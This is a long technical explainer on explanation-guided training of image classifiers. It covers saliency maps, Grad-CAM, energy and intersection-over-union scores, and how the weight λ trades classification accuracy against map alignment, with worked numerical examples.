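# Trading accuracy against explanation alignment when training image classifiers

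## Image classifiers, saliency maps and the added loss term

An image classifier is a program that takes in a picture and returns a probability for each label on a fixed list, such as "waterbird" and "landbird". Nearly all current classifiers are neural networks, whose behaviour depends on millions of adjustable numbers called parameters. Training searches for parameter values that produce the right labels on a large set of example pictures. Some researchers also train the network to base its output on the relevant part of each picture. A person marks the part that ought to matter, a calculation estimates which parts did matter to the output, and training penalises the mismatch. This is called explanation-guided learning or model guidance. Reducing the mismatch can conflict with predicting the right labels, and a weight, λ, sets how much the mismatch counts relative to label errors.

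### Cross-entropy and shortcuts

A network computes a raw score for each label, and a function known as the softmax turns the scores into probabilities that add up to 1. If p is the probability that the network gives to the correct label, the usual training error on that picture is the cross-entropy:

classification loss = −log p

With natural logarithms, the loss is 0.105 when p is 0.9, 0.693 when p is 0.5 and 4.6 when p is 0.01, so confident mistakes produce by far the largest losses. The training program calculates how the average loss changes with each parameter, moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers the loss, and repeats this over many batches of pictures. When a picture can have several labels, as a chest X-ray can, the network makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each label, and the same kind of loss applies to each.

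This formula depends on the image only through p, so two networks that give the same probabilities have the same loss, even if they rely on different features of the image. *Right for the Right Reasons* (Ross, Hughes and Doshi-Velez, 2017) illustrates this with a toy dataset of five-by-five-pixel images in two classes. In the first class, the four corner pixels share a colour and the three top-middle pixels all have different colours. In the second class, neither is true. Either rule alone classifies every image correctly, so the loss does not distinguish between them. Yet each time the researchers restarted training from new random values, the network learned the corner rule.

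That is harmless as long as both rules keep holding. It becomes a problem when the classifier relies on a shortcut, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but not in general. *Distributionally Robust Neural Networks for Group Shifts* (Sagawa, Hashimoto and colleagues, 2019) introduced a dataset called Waterbirds to study such a shortcut. It combines photographs of birds with backgrounds of water or land, so that waterbirds mostly appear over water and landbirds mostly over land. The 4,795 training images include 184 landbirds on water and 56 waterbirds on land, according to *Automated Background Swapping for Robustness against Spurious Backgrounds* (Roder and Schweighofer, 2026). A classifier that used only the background would therefore still label 95% of the training images correctly.

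Sagawa and colleagues' standard network fitted the whole training set, including the exceptions. It averaged 97.3% accuracy on test images but reached only 60.0% on the worst of the four combinations of bird and background. The average is high because it gives the exceptions as little weight as they had in training. The same network would do much worse under a distribution shift, meaning a difference between training and test images that changes which features predict the label. Newer general-purpose models also have this problem. Roder and Schweighofer told Qwen3-VL, a model that handles both pictures and text, to ignore the background, but its accuracy on its worst combination was still only 70.6%.

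### Saliency maps and Grad-CAM

Saliency maps are one way to examine which features a network uses, which the error rate cannot show. A saliency map is an array that scores each region of an image by its computed contribution to the classifier's output for a chosen label. The simplest kind uses the input gradient, which is the derivative of the class score with respect to each pixel, or roughly how much the score would change if that pixel changed slightly. *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks* (Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman, 2013) turned this gradient into a map.

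Pixel-level maps tend to be noisy. Much of the work on guided training instead uses Grad-CAM, from Selvaraju, Cogswell and colleagues (2016), in *Grad-CAM*, which operates deeper inside the network. A convolutional network passes the image through successive layers of filters. Each filter produces a grid of numbers, its feature map, with high values where the filter's pattern occurs. The last such layer is a sensible place to look, because its filters respond to meaningful things such as parts of objects while the grid still preserves where in the image they are. Grad-CAM takes that layer's feature maps, gives each a weight according to how strongly the class score depends on it, and adds them up:

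wₖ = (1/Z) Σᵢ Σⱼ ∂y / ∂Aₖ(i,j)

map = ReLU( Σₖ wₖ Aₖ )

Here y is the score of the chosen class before the softmax, Aₖ is the k-th feature map, (i,j) is a cell of the grid and Z is the number of cells. ReLU replaces negative values with zero. Selvaraju and colleagues included it to keep only evidence for the class. Negative cells are likely to belong to other categories, and without ReLU the maps sometimes highlighted more than the target object.

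For example, suppose a classifier has two filters, each with a two-by-two feature map, and the class is "waterbird". The bird fills the top row of the grid, with water at the bottom left and leaves at the bottom right. The first filter responds to glossy surfaces, including plumage and water. The gradients of the class score at its four cells are 0.8, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.2, so its weight is their average, 0.5. The second filter responds to leaves, and its gradients average −0.5.

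| | Top left (bird) | Top right (bird) | Bottom left (water) | Bottom right (leaves) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First feature map | 6 | 2 | 4 | 0 |
| Second feature map | 0 | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| Weighted sum | 3 | 1 | 2 | −2 |
| After ReLU | 3 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The bottom row of the table is the saliency map. A real one is larger but still coarse. In VGG, a network common at the time, the map is a 14-by-14 grid, so on an image 224 pixels wide each cell covers a square 16 pixels wide. Software then stretches the grid over the photograph, which makes it look like a smooth heatmap.

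Grad-CAM is also an approximation. Every filter gets one weight for the whole grid, so in the example the cell with a gradient of 0.8 and the cell with 0.2 both count at 0.5. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2019) give an example in *Score-CAM* where this seems to go wrong. They took three feature maps from one image, kept only the region each one highlighted, and measured how much the class score rose. The feature map with the largest Grad-CAM weight, which covered the animal's head, produced the smallest rise. A training method that penalises Grad-CAM maps inherits any such errors in them.

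### Masks, the energy score and intersection-over-union

Judging a map, or training on it, requires a reference to compare it with. This reference is a mask, an array with 1 in the image regions that count as relevant and 0 elsewhere. Annotators can trace the object's outline pixel by pixel or draw a rectangle around it, called a bounding box, which takes much less work. When an image contains several objects of the same class, Rao, Böhle and colleagues (2023), in *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations*, use the union of their boxes as the mask. Comparing the mask with a Grad-CAM map requires either shrinking the mask to the map's grid or enlarging the map to the size of the image.

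A box always includes some background at the corners. In *Learning from the Right Regions*, Faruqui and Dubey (2026) explain that in medical images, a box around a lesion also encloses healthy tissue, and a network trained to fill the box with saliency would learn to spread its evidence over that tissue. They therefore penalise saliency outside the box but don't constrain how it is distributed inside.

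Alignment is the measured agreement between saliency map and mask. The measure that recurs most in this literature is the energy score, which comes from Wang and colleagues under the name "energy-based pointing game". With S(i,j) for the positive saliency in a cell and M(i,j) for the mask,

energy score = Σ M(i,j) S(i,j) / Σ S(i,j)

where both sums run over all cells. It is the share of positive saliency that lies inside the mask, from 0 to 1. In the waterbird example, 3 + 1 = 4 of the 6 units of saliency fall on the bird, for a score of 0.67. The older pointing game asked only whether the single highest point of the map lay on the object. By that test the example is a clean hit, although a third of the saliency is on the water.

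Intersection-over-union, the usual measure of overlap in computer vision, compares regions instead of amounts. It keeps only the map's cells above a threshold, then divides the area they share with the mask by the total area the two cover. At a threshold of 1.5, half the example's maximum, the top-left and bottom-left cells remain. They share one cell with the mask and cover three with it, which gives a score of 0.33. At a threshold of 0.5, the top-right cell is also included, and the score rises to 0.67. Rao and colleagues choose the threshold using held-out data.

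The cut also discards differences in strength. If the saliency on the water fell from 2 to 1.6, the energy score would rise to 0.71, but intersection-over-union at half the maximum would stay at 0.33. Because the cut makes intersection-over-union either jump or stay constant as the map changes, it provides no usable gradient for training. The energy score changes smoothly with the map, so Rao and colleagues could use it as a training loss as well as a measure.

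Neither number means much without the size of the mask. A map that spread its saliency evenly over the whole picture would have an energy score equal to the fraction of the picture inside the mask, so a large mask can give a high score even when the map singles out nothing. This probably explains part of the gap between two results for networks without any guidance. *Spatial Supervision Without Attribution Optimization* (Liang, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports an average energy score of 0.79 on a standard collection of bird photographs. On chest X-rays, where findings are often small, Faruqui and Dubey measured 0.14 for a convolutional network and 0.05 to 0.10 for three networks of the newer transformer type. Scores are hardly comparable between networks unless the images and masks are the same.

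The score for a single image can also be far from the average. Liang and colleagues show a photograph of a treecreeper, a small bird, for which the ordinary network's map highlights the tree's bark and has an energy score of 0.41.

### The combined objective

Guided training adds the comparison between map and mask to the quantity that training minimises:

total loss = classification loss + λ × explanation loss

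The explanation loss is large when the saliency map disagrees with the mask. One simple version is the share of saliency outside the mask, which equals one minus the energy score; other versions differ in form and typical size. *Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (Dembinsky, Lucieri and Dengel, 2026) gives the sum above as the classical form of the method. The map must be differentiable, meaning the program can calculate how a small change in each parameter would alter it, so that training can lower the explanation loss step by step. During training, the map is normally computed for a correct label, whatever the network currently predicts. Pictures without a mask contribute only their classification loss, and the trained network needs no masks.

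With λ = 0, the loss is that of an ordinary classifier, which is the baseline for every comparison. As λ grows, a given reduction in explanation loss can offset a larger increase in classification loss. Suppose one network gives the waterbird a probability of 0.9 and has an energy score of 0.67, as above, while another gives it 0.8 and has an energy score of 0.90. Their classification losses are 0.105 and 0.223, and their explanation losses are 0.33 and 0.10. At λ = 0.1, the first network has the lower total loss, 0.14 against 0.23. At λ = 1, the second does, 0.32 against 0.44. The order changes at a λ of about 0.5.

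It is not directly a rate of exchange between alignment and accuracy. Both networks in the example label the picture correctly, so the one with the better-placed map is less confident but no less accurate on that picture. Whether a rise in classification loss leads to wrong labels depends on how many pictures lie close to the boundary between classes, and can only be determined by experiment.

When λ is very large, the classification loss has little effect on training. A network that gives the same output for every image has input gradients of zero everywhere, so a penalty on gradients is also zero. When Ross and colleagues set the weight on their penalty too high, their network did no better than random guessing.

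### From gradient penalties to boxes

The method in its present form goes back to that 2017 paper. Ross and colleagues wrote the explanation loss as a penalty on input gradients in places that a person had marked as irrelevant:

explanation loss = Σₙ Σ_d [ (1 − M(n,d)) × ∂/∂x(n,d) Σₖ log p(n,k) ]²

In this formula, x(n,d) is pixel d of image n, and p(n,k) is the probability the network assigns to label k for that image. The factor 1 − M(n,d) equals 1 outside the mask and 0 inside it, so only gradients outside the mask add to the loss. The paper writes this factor as a single array, A, which marks the irrelevant pixels. Squaring the gradients penalizes large ones, whether positive or negative. The full objective also included a small standard penalty on the size of the parameters.

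They had also considered training the network to have large gradients in the relevant places, but decided against it. An accurate network should often have small gradients there, when an image lies far from the boundary between classes, and nobody knows in advance how large the right gradient is. They also preferred a penalty to deleting the irrelevant pixels, since human markings may be imprecise.

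On the toy images, marking the corners as irrelevant made the network switch to the other rule. A harder test used handwritten digits with a small grey square in one corner of each image. The shade of the square depended on the digit in the training images but was random in the test images. An unguided network classified 99.6% of the training images correctly and 55% of the test images. With the squares marked as irrelevant, test accuracy rose to about 96%, matching the same network's accuracy on digits without squares. The networks were very small by present standards, and the researchers had added the shortcut themselves, so they knew exactly where it was.

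Individual pixels in a photograph mean little to a person, so a pixel-level gradient is hard to interpret and the mask is hard to specify, as Ross and colleagues noted. In *Tell Me Where to Look*, Li, Wu and colleagues (2018) used the coarser Grad-CAM maps for the comparison instead. In one of their examples, a network trained to recognize boats on a standard photo collection classified 70% of pictures showing only water as containing a boat. Their added loss term was the squared difference between the Grad-CAM map and an outline of the object. In a second experiment, on photographs of an industrial camera, they replaced the outlines with hand-drawn boxes, 20 for each of the two classes.

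Schramowski, Stammer and colleagues (2020), in *Making deep neural networks right for the right scientific reasons*, applied the 2017 penalty to the gradients of the last convolutional layer, which Grad-CAM also uses, instead of those of the pixels. They also made the marking interactive, so that a user looks at the network's maps and points out what is wrong with them before training continues. In one set of photographs, the maps showed that the network recognised horses by a source tag in the bottom-left corner.

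By 2023 there were enough variants for Rao and colleagues to compare them systematically on two large photo collections, with boxes as the only annotation. The most recent work still uses a loss that is the sum of the same two terms. Faruqui and Dubey apply this loss to 15,000 chest X-rays with boxes drawn by radiologists, and compare each finding's map only with the boxes for that finding. However, the shift to Grad-CAM was never complete. Dembinsky and colleagues went back to input gradients for most of their experiments.

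Someone must still choose λ, and the choice can reduce accuracy. On the bird photographs, Liang and colleagues trained one network directly on its own class activation maps, close relatives of Grad-CAM. Its score on a standard localisation test rose from 0.584 to 0.769, while its accuracy fell by about 1.2 percentage points. Whether that trade is acceptable depends on what the classifier is for and on whether the better map reflects a real change in how the network classifies, which Dembinsky and colleagues warn against assuming. The training data cannot determine whether the trade is acceptable, since a person fixes λ before the two losses are added together.

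## What the weight does during optimisation

During training, λ scales one of two gradients. For each batch of pictures, the program computes g, which lists the derivative of the classification loss with respect to every parameter, and h, which lists the same derivatives for the explanation loss. It then updates the parameters:

new parameters = old parameters − η (g + λh)

Here η is the learning rate, a small number that sets the length of the step. Doubling λ doubles the part of the update that comes from the map.

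### When the two gradients conflict

For a short step, the two losses change by approximately

change in classification loss ≈ −η (g·g + λ g·h)

change in explanation loss ≈ −η (g·h + λ h·h)

where the dot means multiplying two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Since g·g and h·h are never negative, the outcome depends on g·h. If it is positive, a step that lowers one loss also helps to lower the other. If it is negative, the two gradients work against each other. Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, call such gradients conflicting, and define conflict as a negative cosine of the angle between them.

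Suppose a network has only two parameters, with g = (2, 0) and h = (−1, 1). The dot product g·h is −2 and the cosine is −0.71. Per unit of η, the classification loss changes by 2λ − 4 and the explanation loss by 2 − 2λ. If λ is below 1, the explanation loss rises, even though training penalises it. If λ is above 2, the classification loss rises. If λ is between 1 and 2, both losses fall even though the gradients conflict.

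A fixed weight λ on the explanation loss can have far more influence late in training than at the start, because the gradient of the classification loss shrinks as the classifier improves. If p is the probability assigned to the correct label, the derivative of −log p with respect to that label's raw score is p − 1, so its size drops from 0.1 to 0.01 when p rises from 0.9 to 0.99. An explanation loss computed from raw scores need not shrink in the same way.

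Yu and colleagues point out that g + λh is still the right direction for lowering the total loss when the gradients conflict, so conflict alone isn't harmful. They expect trouble when the gradients conflict, one is much longer than the other, and the losses curve sharply. The straight-line estimates above then overstate the improvement in the dominant loss and understate the damage to the other. Their remedy removes from each gradient the part that opposes the other. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (2022) shows that this amounts to rescaling the losses at every step. In the two-parameter example, starting from λ = 1, the remedy gives the same direction as λ = 1.33.

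There is little direct evidence on how often a saliency loss conflicts with classification. The closest measurement comes from *FISHER* (2026), where a transformer both classified aquatic species and outlined the animals. The cosine between the two tasks' gradients repeatedly turned negative. Outlining an animal is a different task from constraining a saliency map, though both use spatial annotations. *Explanation-Aware Learning for Enhanced Interpretability in Biomedical Imaging* (Faruqui and Dubey, 2026) plots the two losses for a network that detects fluid around the lungs, trained with λ = 0.25. Both losses fell together, and the classification loss fell much like that of an unguided network, although peak validation accuracy was about 1% lower. These falling losses don't rule out conflict, since both losses also fall in the example above when λ is between 1 and 2.

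### Differentiating a map that contains derivatives

To obtain h, the program must work out how each parameter affects the saliency map, and the map is itself built from derivatives. In Grad-CAM, the map is a sum of feature maps Aₖ multiplied by channel weights wₖ. For a parameter θ, and in cells where the sum is positive, the product rule gives

∂map/∂θ = Σₖ ( wₖ ∂Aₖ/∂θ + Aₖ ∂wₖ/∂θ )

The first term describes how the feature maps change and the second how the channel weights change. Since wₖ is an average of the derivatives ∂y/∂Aₖ, its derivative with respect to θ is an average of the second-order derivatives ∂²y/∂θ∂Aₖ. The derivative of an input-gradient map has only second-order terms.

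Most convolutional networks use ReLU, whose graph consists of two straight pieces, but their second-order derivatives don't vanish. *A Closer Look at Double Backpropagation* (Etmann, 2019) explains why. If y = v × ReLU(u × x) and u × x is positive, the slope of y with respect to x is uv. This slope stays the same when x changes slightly, but it varies with u and v, the parameters that training adjusts. The slope jumps when u × x crosses zero, but averaging over a batch of images smooths out many such jumps.

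The extra derivatives take time and memory. In effect, the program treats the forward and gradient calculations as one network of twice the depth and differentiates through all of it. Etmann counts the linear operations, which take up most of the running time. A network with L layers needs 2L − 1 of them per step in ordinary training and 5L − 2 with a typical penalty on input gradients, or 31 and 78 for 16 layers. The slowdown in practice can be worse. Zhang, Williams and Toni (2023), in *Targeted Activation Penalties Help CNNs Ignore Spurious Signals*, timed the penalty of Ross and colleagues on VGG-16, which has 16 such layers. The penalty slowed training from 12.1 to 2.6 steps per second and raised memory use from 4.4 to 9.7 gigabytes. Their own method, which penalises the feature maps directly in the marked regions and has no derivative in the loss, ran at 11.8 steps per second. However,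 it suppresses features there whether or not the output depends on them.

Grad-CAM takes less computation than input gradients when it uses the last convolutional layer, because the inner derivative only has to reach back to that layer. It could still be slow if each picture's map needed a separate backward pass. *CAMAL* (Hundal, Dong and colleagues, 2026) avoids this by adding up the class scores of the whole batch and differentiating the sum once. Each picture gets the same derivatives as it would alone, because its score doesn't depend on another picture's feature maps. This would fail if a later layer mixed information between pictures, as batch normalisation does during training.

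### Treating the channel weights as constants

A common shortcut is to drop the second term of the product rule. The program calculates wₖ as usual but treats it as a constant when it computes h, so it needs no second-order derivatives. The shortcut can't work for a map made only of input gradients, because nothing would remain to differentiate.

In their later work on 14 chest findings, Faruqui and Dubey keep the full calculation for EfficientNet-B1, a convolutional network, and use the shortcut for their three transformers. The layers after the feature maps determine what the shortcut leaves out. Liang and colleagues analyse the simplest case, in which the network averages each feature map over the grid and a final linear layer multiplies the averages by coefficients vₖ. The derivative of the class score is then vₖ/Z in every cell, so wₖ is also vₖ/Z. The shortcut treats wₖ as a constant,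 so the explanation loss can't change the final layer. If one filter responds to water, training with the full calculation can lower the coefficient linking it to "waterbird", while training with the shortcut can only alter the filter's response.

EfficientNet-B1 has this simple structure, so the full calculation adds little beyond updates to the final layer. In the two ViTs, Faruqui and Dubey take the feature maps from before the last block of layers. The channel weights there depend on that whole block and vary from image to image, so the shortcut discards more. Training with the shortcut still changes the maps. For one of the ViTs, the energy score rose from 0.052 without guidance to 0.551 at λ = 1. But comparing their convolutional network with their transformers at the same λ also compares two ways of computing h.

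A related test by Liang and colleagues also found a difference between architectures. They added a gate, a small layer that scales each cell of the feature map, and trained it to match the boxes. After training, they computed Grad-CAM with and without the part of the gradient that runs through the gate. On ResNet-50, which ends in averaging and a linear layer, leaving that part out lowered the localisation score only from 0.715 to 0.712. On a Swin transformer, leaving it out eliminated the apparent gain from guidance. Because they removed it only after training, the test doesn't measure how the gradient path through the gate affects learning. The results suggest that findings about gradient paths in one architecture may not carry over to another.

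### λ as an exchange rate

Training settles when the update is zero, which means g = −λh. Unless both gradients are zero, they then point in exactly opposite directions. Successful runs therefore normally end with the two gradients in complete conflict.

The same equation implies that, near the minimum, any small parameter change that lowers the explanation loss raises the classification loss by λ times as much. At λ = 0.5, lowering the explanation loss by a further 0.01 raises the classification loss by about 0.005. A larger λ leads to a better-aligned map because training continues until each further reduction in explanation loss would cause a larger rise in classification loss.

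The exchange rate between the classification loss and the explanation loss depends on the units of the explanation loss. Multiplying the explanation loss by ten and dividing λ by ten leaves training unchanged. Faruqui and Dubey used values of λ from 0.1 to 1, whereas Ross and colleagues used λ = 1000 in most of their experiments, which made their two terms similar in size. Their larger value doesn't mean that their constraint was a thousand times as strong. The rate also applies only to the training losses, and only for small changes around a minimum.

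### The Pareto front and the points a weighted sum misses

A trained network belongs to the Pareto front if no other trained network is at least as good on every measure and better on one. Here the two measures are the losses, and lower is better. With a positive λ, the network with the lowest total loss is always on the front, since a network that was better on one loss and no worse on the other would have a lower total. The reverse doesn't hold. Suppose three networks are available:

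| Network | Classification loss | Explanation loss | Total at λ = 0.3 | Total at λ = 0.6 | Total at λ = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.10 | 0.60 | 0.28 | 0.46 | 0.70 |
| B | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.42 | 0.54 | 0.70 |
| C | 0.40 | 0.10 | 0.43 | 0.46 | 0.50 |

All three networks are on the front, but B never has the lowest total, because A beats it whenever λ is below 1 and C beats it whenever λ is above one third. As λ rises past 0.6, the best network changes abruptly from A to C. Someone who wanted the lowest classification loss with an explanation loss of at most 0.40 would choose B, but could not obtain it by minimising the total at any λ.

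On a graph with explanation loss on the horizontal axis and classification loss on the vertical, networks with equal totals lie on a straight line of slope −λ. Minimising the total moves this line down until it touches the last available point. B lies above the straight line from A to C, so for any λ, either A or C has a lower total than B. If the front is convex, meaning it bulges towards the origin, the line can touch every part of it as λ varies. *Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (2022) notes that when the losses are convex functions of the parameters, trying enough loss weights can explore the whole front.

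Neural networks don't satisfy that condition. Hu, Xian and colleagues (2023) prove in *Revisiting Scalarization in Multi-Task Learning* that weighted sums generally miss parts of the front even in networks with two linear layers, if the shared layer is too narrow to serve all tasks fully. In their example with three tasks, the missed point is the one that balances the tasks best. They studied regression tasks, so their proof doesn't establish that a guided image classifier with two losses has such gaps. Still, an abrupt change between neighbouring values of λ could come from a gap in the front rather than from a programming error or random variation.

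Training may still produce a network like B before it reaches a minimum. Rao and colleagues therefore build their fronts from every checkpoint saved at three values of λ, not just the final network for each.

### An example with two features

A linear model is simple enough to solve exactly. Let o be an object feature, b a background feature and t the target to predict. All three have mean 0 and variance 1, and the two features are uncorrelated. In the training data, the covariance with the target is 0.7 for the object and 0.5 for the background. The model predicts αo + βb. Its average squared error is

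1 − 1.4α − β + α² + β² = 0.26 + (α − 0.7)² + (β − 0.5)²

The derivative of the prediction with respect to b is β, so β² is the squared gradient on the irrelevant input, the same quantity that Ross and colleagues penalise. Adding λβ² doesn't affect the best α, which remains 0.7. For β, setting the derivative of the total to zero gives

2(β − 0.5) + 2λβ = 0, so β = 0.5 / (1 + λ)

With α = 0.7, the error on similar data is 0.51 − β + β². If the background's covariance with the target changes from 0.5 to −0.5 at test time, as if the waterbirds now appeared on land, the error becomes 0.51 + β + β².

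| λ | Background coefficient β | Error on similar data | Error after the sign flips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.26 | 1.26 |
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.32 | 0.82 |
| 10 | 0.045 | 0.47 | 0.56 |
| Very large | 0 | 0.51 | 0.51 |

After the flip, the unguided model does worse than one that ignores both features, which would always predict 0 and have an error of 1. As the weight grows, the errors on similar and flipped data both tend to 0.51, the error from using the object alone. The constraint raises the error on similar data because the background helps predict the label there.

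Between λ = 0 and λ = 1, the penalty β² falls from 0.25 to 0.0625 while the error on similar data rises by 0.0625, an average increase in error of one third of a unit per unit of penalty removed. For the next small reduction in the penalty, this ratio is 0 at λ = 0 and 1 at λ = 1. The ratio is small at first because, at the minimum of the ordinary error, a small change in β barely affects that error.

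The best λ depends on how often the flip will occur. If a fraction q of future cases is flipped, the average error is lowest at β = 0.5 − q, which corresponds to λ = q / (0.5 − q) when q is below one half. The best λ is then 1 if a quarter of the cases are flipped and 10 if about 45% are. The training data contain no flipped cases, so q can't be estimated from them.

Ross and colleagues observed a similarly gradual change in a small neural network. On their toy images, the network used a mixture of the corner rule and the top-middle rule across a wide range of settings before it switched over fully.

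The features in the example are fixed and uncorrelated, unlike those in a deep network. If the correlation between object and background were 0.5, the unguided error would be 0.48, and removing the background entirely would raise it by only 0.03, because the object feature would already carry most of the same information. A deep network also learns its features during training. A filter centred on the bird usually covers some of the surrounding water, so the network may move background information into cells inside the mask. The map then improves even though the network still uses the shortcut. This can't happen in the linear model, because β is exactly the influence of the background.

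The linear model also has a single minimum, which training reaches from any starting point. A deep network has many, so the result can depend on its initial parameters and on when λ takes effect.

Finally, the example assumes that the covariances are known exactly, whereas a deep network learns from a limited set of images and can nearly memorise them. Hu and colleagues note that in a wide enough network every task can reach its own best training loss, so the front shrinks to a single point and every choice of weights leads there. Large guided classifiers may come close to this on their training images. At λ = 1, all four of Faruqui and Dubey's networks got all 14 findings right on 90% to 99% of the training images, but on only about 73% to 75% of the validation images. If the explanation loss can also approach its minimum, g and h both approach zero and λ no longer measures the rate at which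 one loss trades against the other. It can still affect which of the many well-fitting networks training reaches, but any drop in accuracy then appears only on new images.

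## How the weight is set

λ depends on the units of the explanation loss, so its value is meaningful only alongside the loss it multiplies. When Rao and colleagues adapted the gradient penalty of Ross and colleagues to other saliency maps, they tried values around 0.00001, 100 million times smaller than the original 1000. The two versions scale the map differently before squaring it.

### Four explanation losses

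Rao and colleagues compared four explanation losses. Let S be the positive saliency in a cell, M the mask and N the number of cells. Ŝ is the saliency after dividing the whole map by its largest value. For one image and one class, with every sum running over all cells:

energy loss = − Σ M S / Σ S

L1 loss = (1/N) Σ |M − Ŝ|

per-pixel cross-entropy = − (1 / Σ M) Σ M log Ŝ

RRR* loss = Σ (1 − M) Ŝ²

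The energy loss is the energy score with a minus sign. Minimizing it is the same as minimizing the share of saliency outside the mask, because the two differ only by the constant 1. The L1 loss is the average absolute difference between the saliency map and the mask, so it is lowest when saliency fills the mask evenly and is zero elsewhere. Per-pixel cross-entropy covers only the cells inside the mask, so background saliency adds nothing to it, and it falls as the values of those cells approach the map's maximum.

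RRR*, the generalised penalty of Ross and colleagues, covers only the cells outside the mask. There, Ŝ also includes negative saliency, which squaring turns into a positive penalty. RRR* is the only one of the four that sums cells without dividing by anything that grows with map size.

### The same map under each loss

Suppose a saliency map has 7 by 7 cells and the mask covers 12 of them. Six cells inside the mask have the value 1, ten cells outside it have the value 0.5, and all the others are 0. The total saliency is 6 + 5 = 11, so the energy score is 6/11, or 0.545. For the L1 loss, the six empty mask cells are each off by 1 and the ten outside cells by 0.5, which gives 11/49, or 0.224. The RRR* loss is 10 × 0.25 = 2.5.

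Copying each cell into a block of 32 by 32 pixels makes the map cover an image 224 pixels wide. The location of the saliency, the energy score and the L1 loss stay the same, but RRR* adds up 1,024 times as many cells and rises to 2,560. For RRR* to constrain the network as strongly as before, λ would have to be 1,024 times smaller.

| Loss | Values of λ tried by Rao and colleagues | Loss on the 7×7 map | Loss on the 224×224 map |
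|---|---|---|---|
| Energy | 0.0005, 0.001, 0.005 | −0.545 | −0.545 |
| L1 | 0.001, 0.005, 0.01 | 0.224 | 0.224 |
| Per-pixel cross-entropy | 0.0001, 0.0005, 0.001 | infinite | infinite |
| RRR* | 0.000005, 0.00001, 0.00005 | 2.5 | 2,560 |

Rao and colleagues enlarge their maps to the size of the image, using smooth interpolation instead of copying. This probably explains much of why their RRR* weights are so small.

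The smallest weights can still produce the strongest constraint. Suppose training lowers the ten outside cells from 0.5 to 0.4. At the largest λ in each row, the total loss falls by 0.00027 with the energy loss, by 0.00020 with L1 and by 0.046 with RRR* on the enlarged map. The same change could therefore offset a rise in classification loss about 170 times as large under RRR* as under the energy loss. With per-pixel cross-entropy, the change would not lower the total loss. Real maps can differ a lot from this one, and the RRR* sum is much smaller if only a few pixels come close to the maximum.

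Per-pixel cross-entropy is infinite here because six mask cells are 0 and the logarithm of 0 is minus infinity. A program can replace the zeros with a small number, but the loss then depends on that number. The loss is 2.3 with 0.01 and 9.2 with 0.00000001. In a reproducibility study of part of this work, Sauter, Miletić and colleagues (2024) had to abandon this loss because training returned an undefined value. Zeros in the map may have been the cause, because the slope of the logarithm is infinite at 0, the slope of the ReLU that produced the zero is 0, and their product is undefined.

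### Matching the size of the two terms

Ross and colleagues recommend raising λ until the classification loss and the weighted explanation loss are roughly equal. In their test, accuracy was highest when the two terms were similar at the start of training, and a λ ten times too large or too small did little harm.

The usual alternative is to pick the λ with the best accuracy on held-out validation images. They advise against this when those images contain the same shortcut as the training images. In the linear example with an object feature and a background feature, every increase in λ raised the error on data similar to the training data, so this method would have picked λ = 0.

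Matching the two terms corrects for the units of the explanation loss. A network that gives each of two classes a probability of 0.5 has a classification loss of 0.693. For the map above, the weighted explanation loss equals this value at λ = 3.1 with the L1 loss, at 0.28 with RRR* on the small map and at 0.00027 with RRR* on the enlarged one.

With the energy loss, however, the matching λ depends on an arbitrary choice of how to write the loss. Its size is 0.545 as Rao and colleagues write it, which gives a λ of 1.3, and 0.455 as the share outside the mask, which gives 1.5. Both versions train the network identically at the same λ. At an energy score of 0.9, the two sizes are 0.9 and 0.1, and the matching weights differ by a factor of nine. The parameters move according to the gradient of the loss, and the size of the loss is only a rough guide to its gradient.

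The matching λ also depends on when in training the losses are compared. Rao and colleagues start guided training from networks they have already fine-tuned to classify the same photographs. If such a network gives the correct label a probability of 0.99, its classification loss is 0.01, and the matching λ for the share outside the mask drops from 1.5 to 0.02.

This could partly explain why Faruqui and Dubey, who penalise a similar share, use weights of 0.1 to 1, exactly 200 times those of Rao and colleagues. The difference could also come from how a program combines the images in a batch, since the formulas above describe one image. Adding up the explanation losses of 64 images, the batch size that Rao and colleagues use, with λ = 0.005 has the same effect as averaging them with λ = 0.32.

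Making the classification and explanation terms of the loss equal in size doesn't guarantee that the network gives up a shortcut. On their toy images, Ross and colleagues used λ = 1000 to make the network switch from the corner rule to the top-middle rule. They used λ = 1,000,000 to remove the second rule as well, and accuracy fell to chance. No other rule could classify the images, so giving up the second one greatly increased the classification loss.

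### Searching over a grid

A more direct method is to train the network at many values of λ and compare the results. Friedrich, Stammer and colleagues (2022), in *A Typology for Exploring the Mitigation of Shortcut Behavior*, did so for five explanation losses, with values from 0.01 to 1,000,000 and five random starts for each. They used the digits with grey squares from Ross and colleagues and a set of clothing pictures with the same squares. These are the values they chose:

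| Explanation loss | λ for digits | λ for clothing |
|---|---|---|
| Penalty on input gradients (Ross and colleagues) | 10 | 100 |
| The same penalty on Grad-CAM maps | 1 | 1 |
| Penalty using influence functions, which estimate how altering a training image would change the network | 100,000 | 100,000 |
| CDEP, a penalty on the separately computed contribution of a marked region | 1,000,000 | 1,000,000 |
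| HINT, the squared gap between a Grad-CAM map and a mask of the object | 1,000 | 0.1 |

The value for CDEP is at the edge of the grid, so the best one may be higher. For HINT, the best λ differs by a factor of 10,000 between two datasets with the same image size, network and formula. This may be because no value worked on the clothing pictures, where HINT reached 58.2% accuracy, against 58.3% without guidance. When every setting does about equally badly, chance largely determines which one scores best.

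Friedrich and colleagues picked the λ with the highest accuracy on test images where the shade of the square no longer indicated the label. Such images are seldom available for datasets with real shortcuts. On photographs of skin lesions, where the team knew of one shortcut but suspected others, the test accuracies gave no clear guidance on which λ to choose. A grid search can measure the effect of λ, but researchers still have to decide which images and which measure should count.

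Large values of λ also made training unstable, and some runs collapsed to random guessing, especially with HINT, CDEP and the influence-function penalty. To prevent this, Friedrich and colleagues limited the explanation loss to a fixed maximum, which allowed them to train with larger values. If a program replaces every loss above the maximum with the maximum itself, the gradient there is zero, so the explanation loss doesn't correct the worst maps until the classification loss happens to change them.

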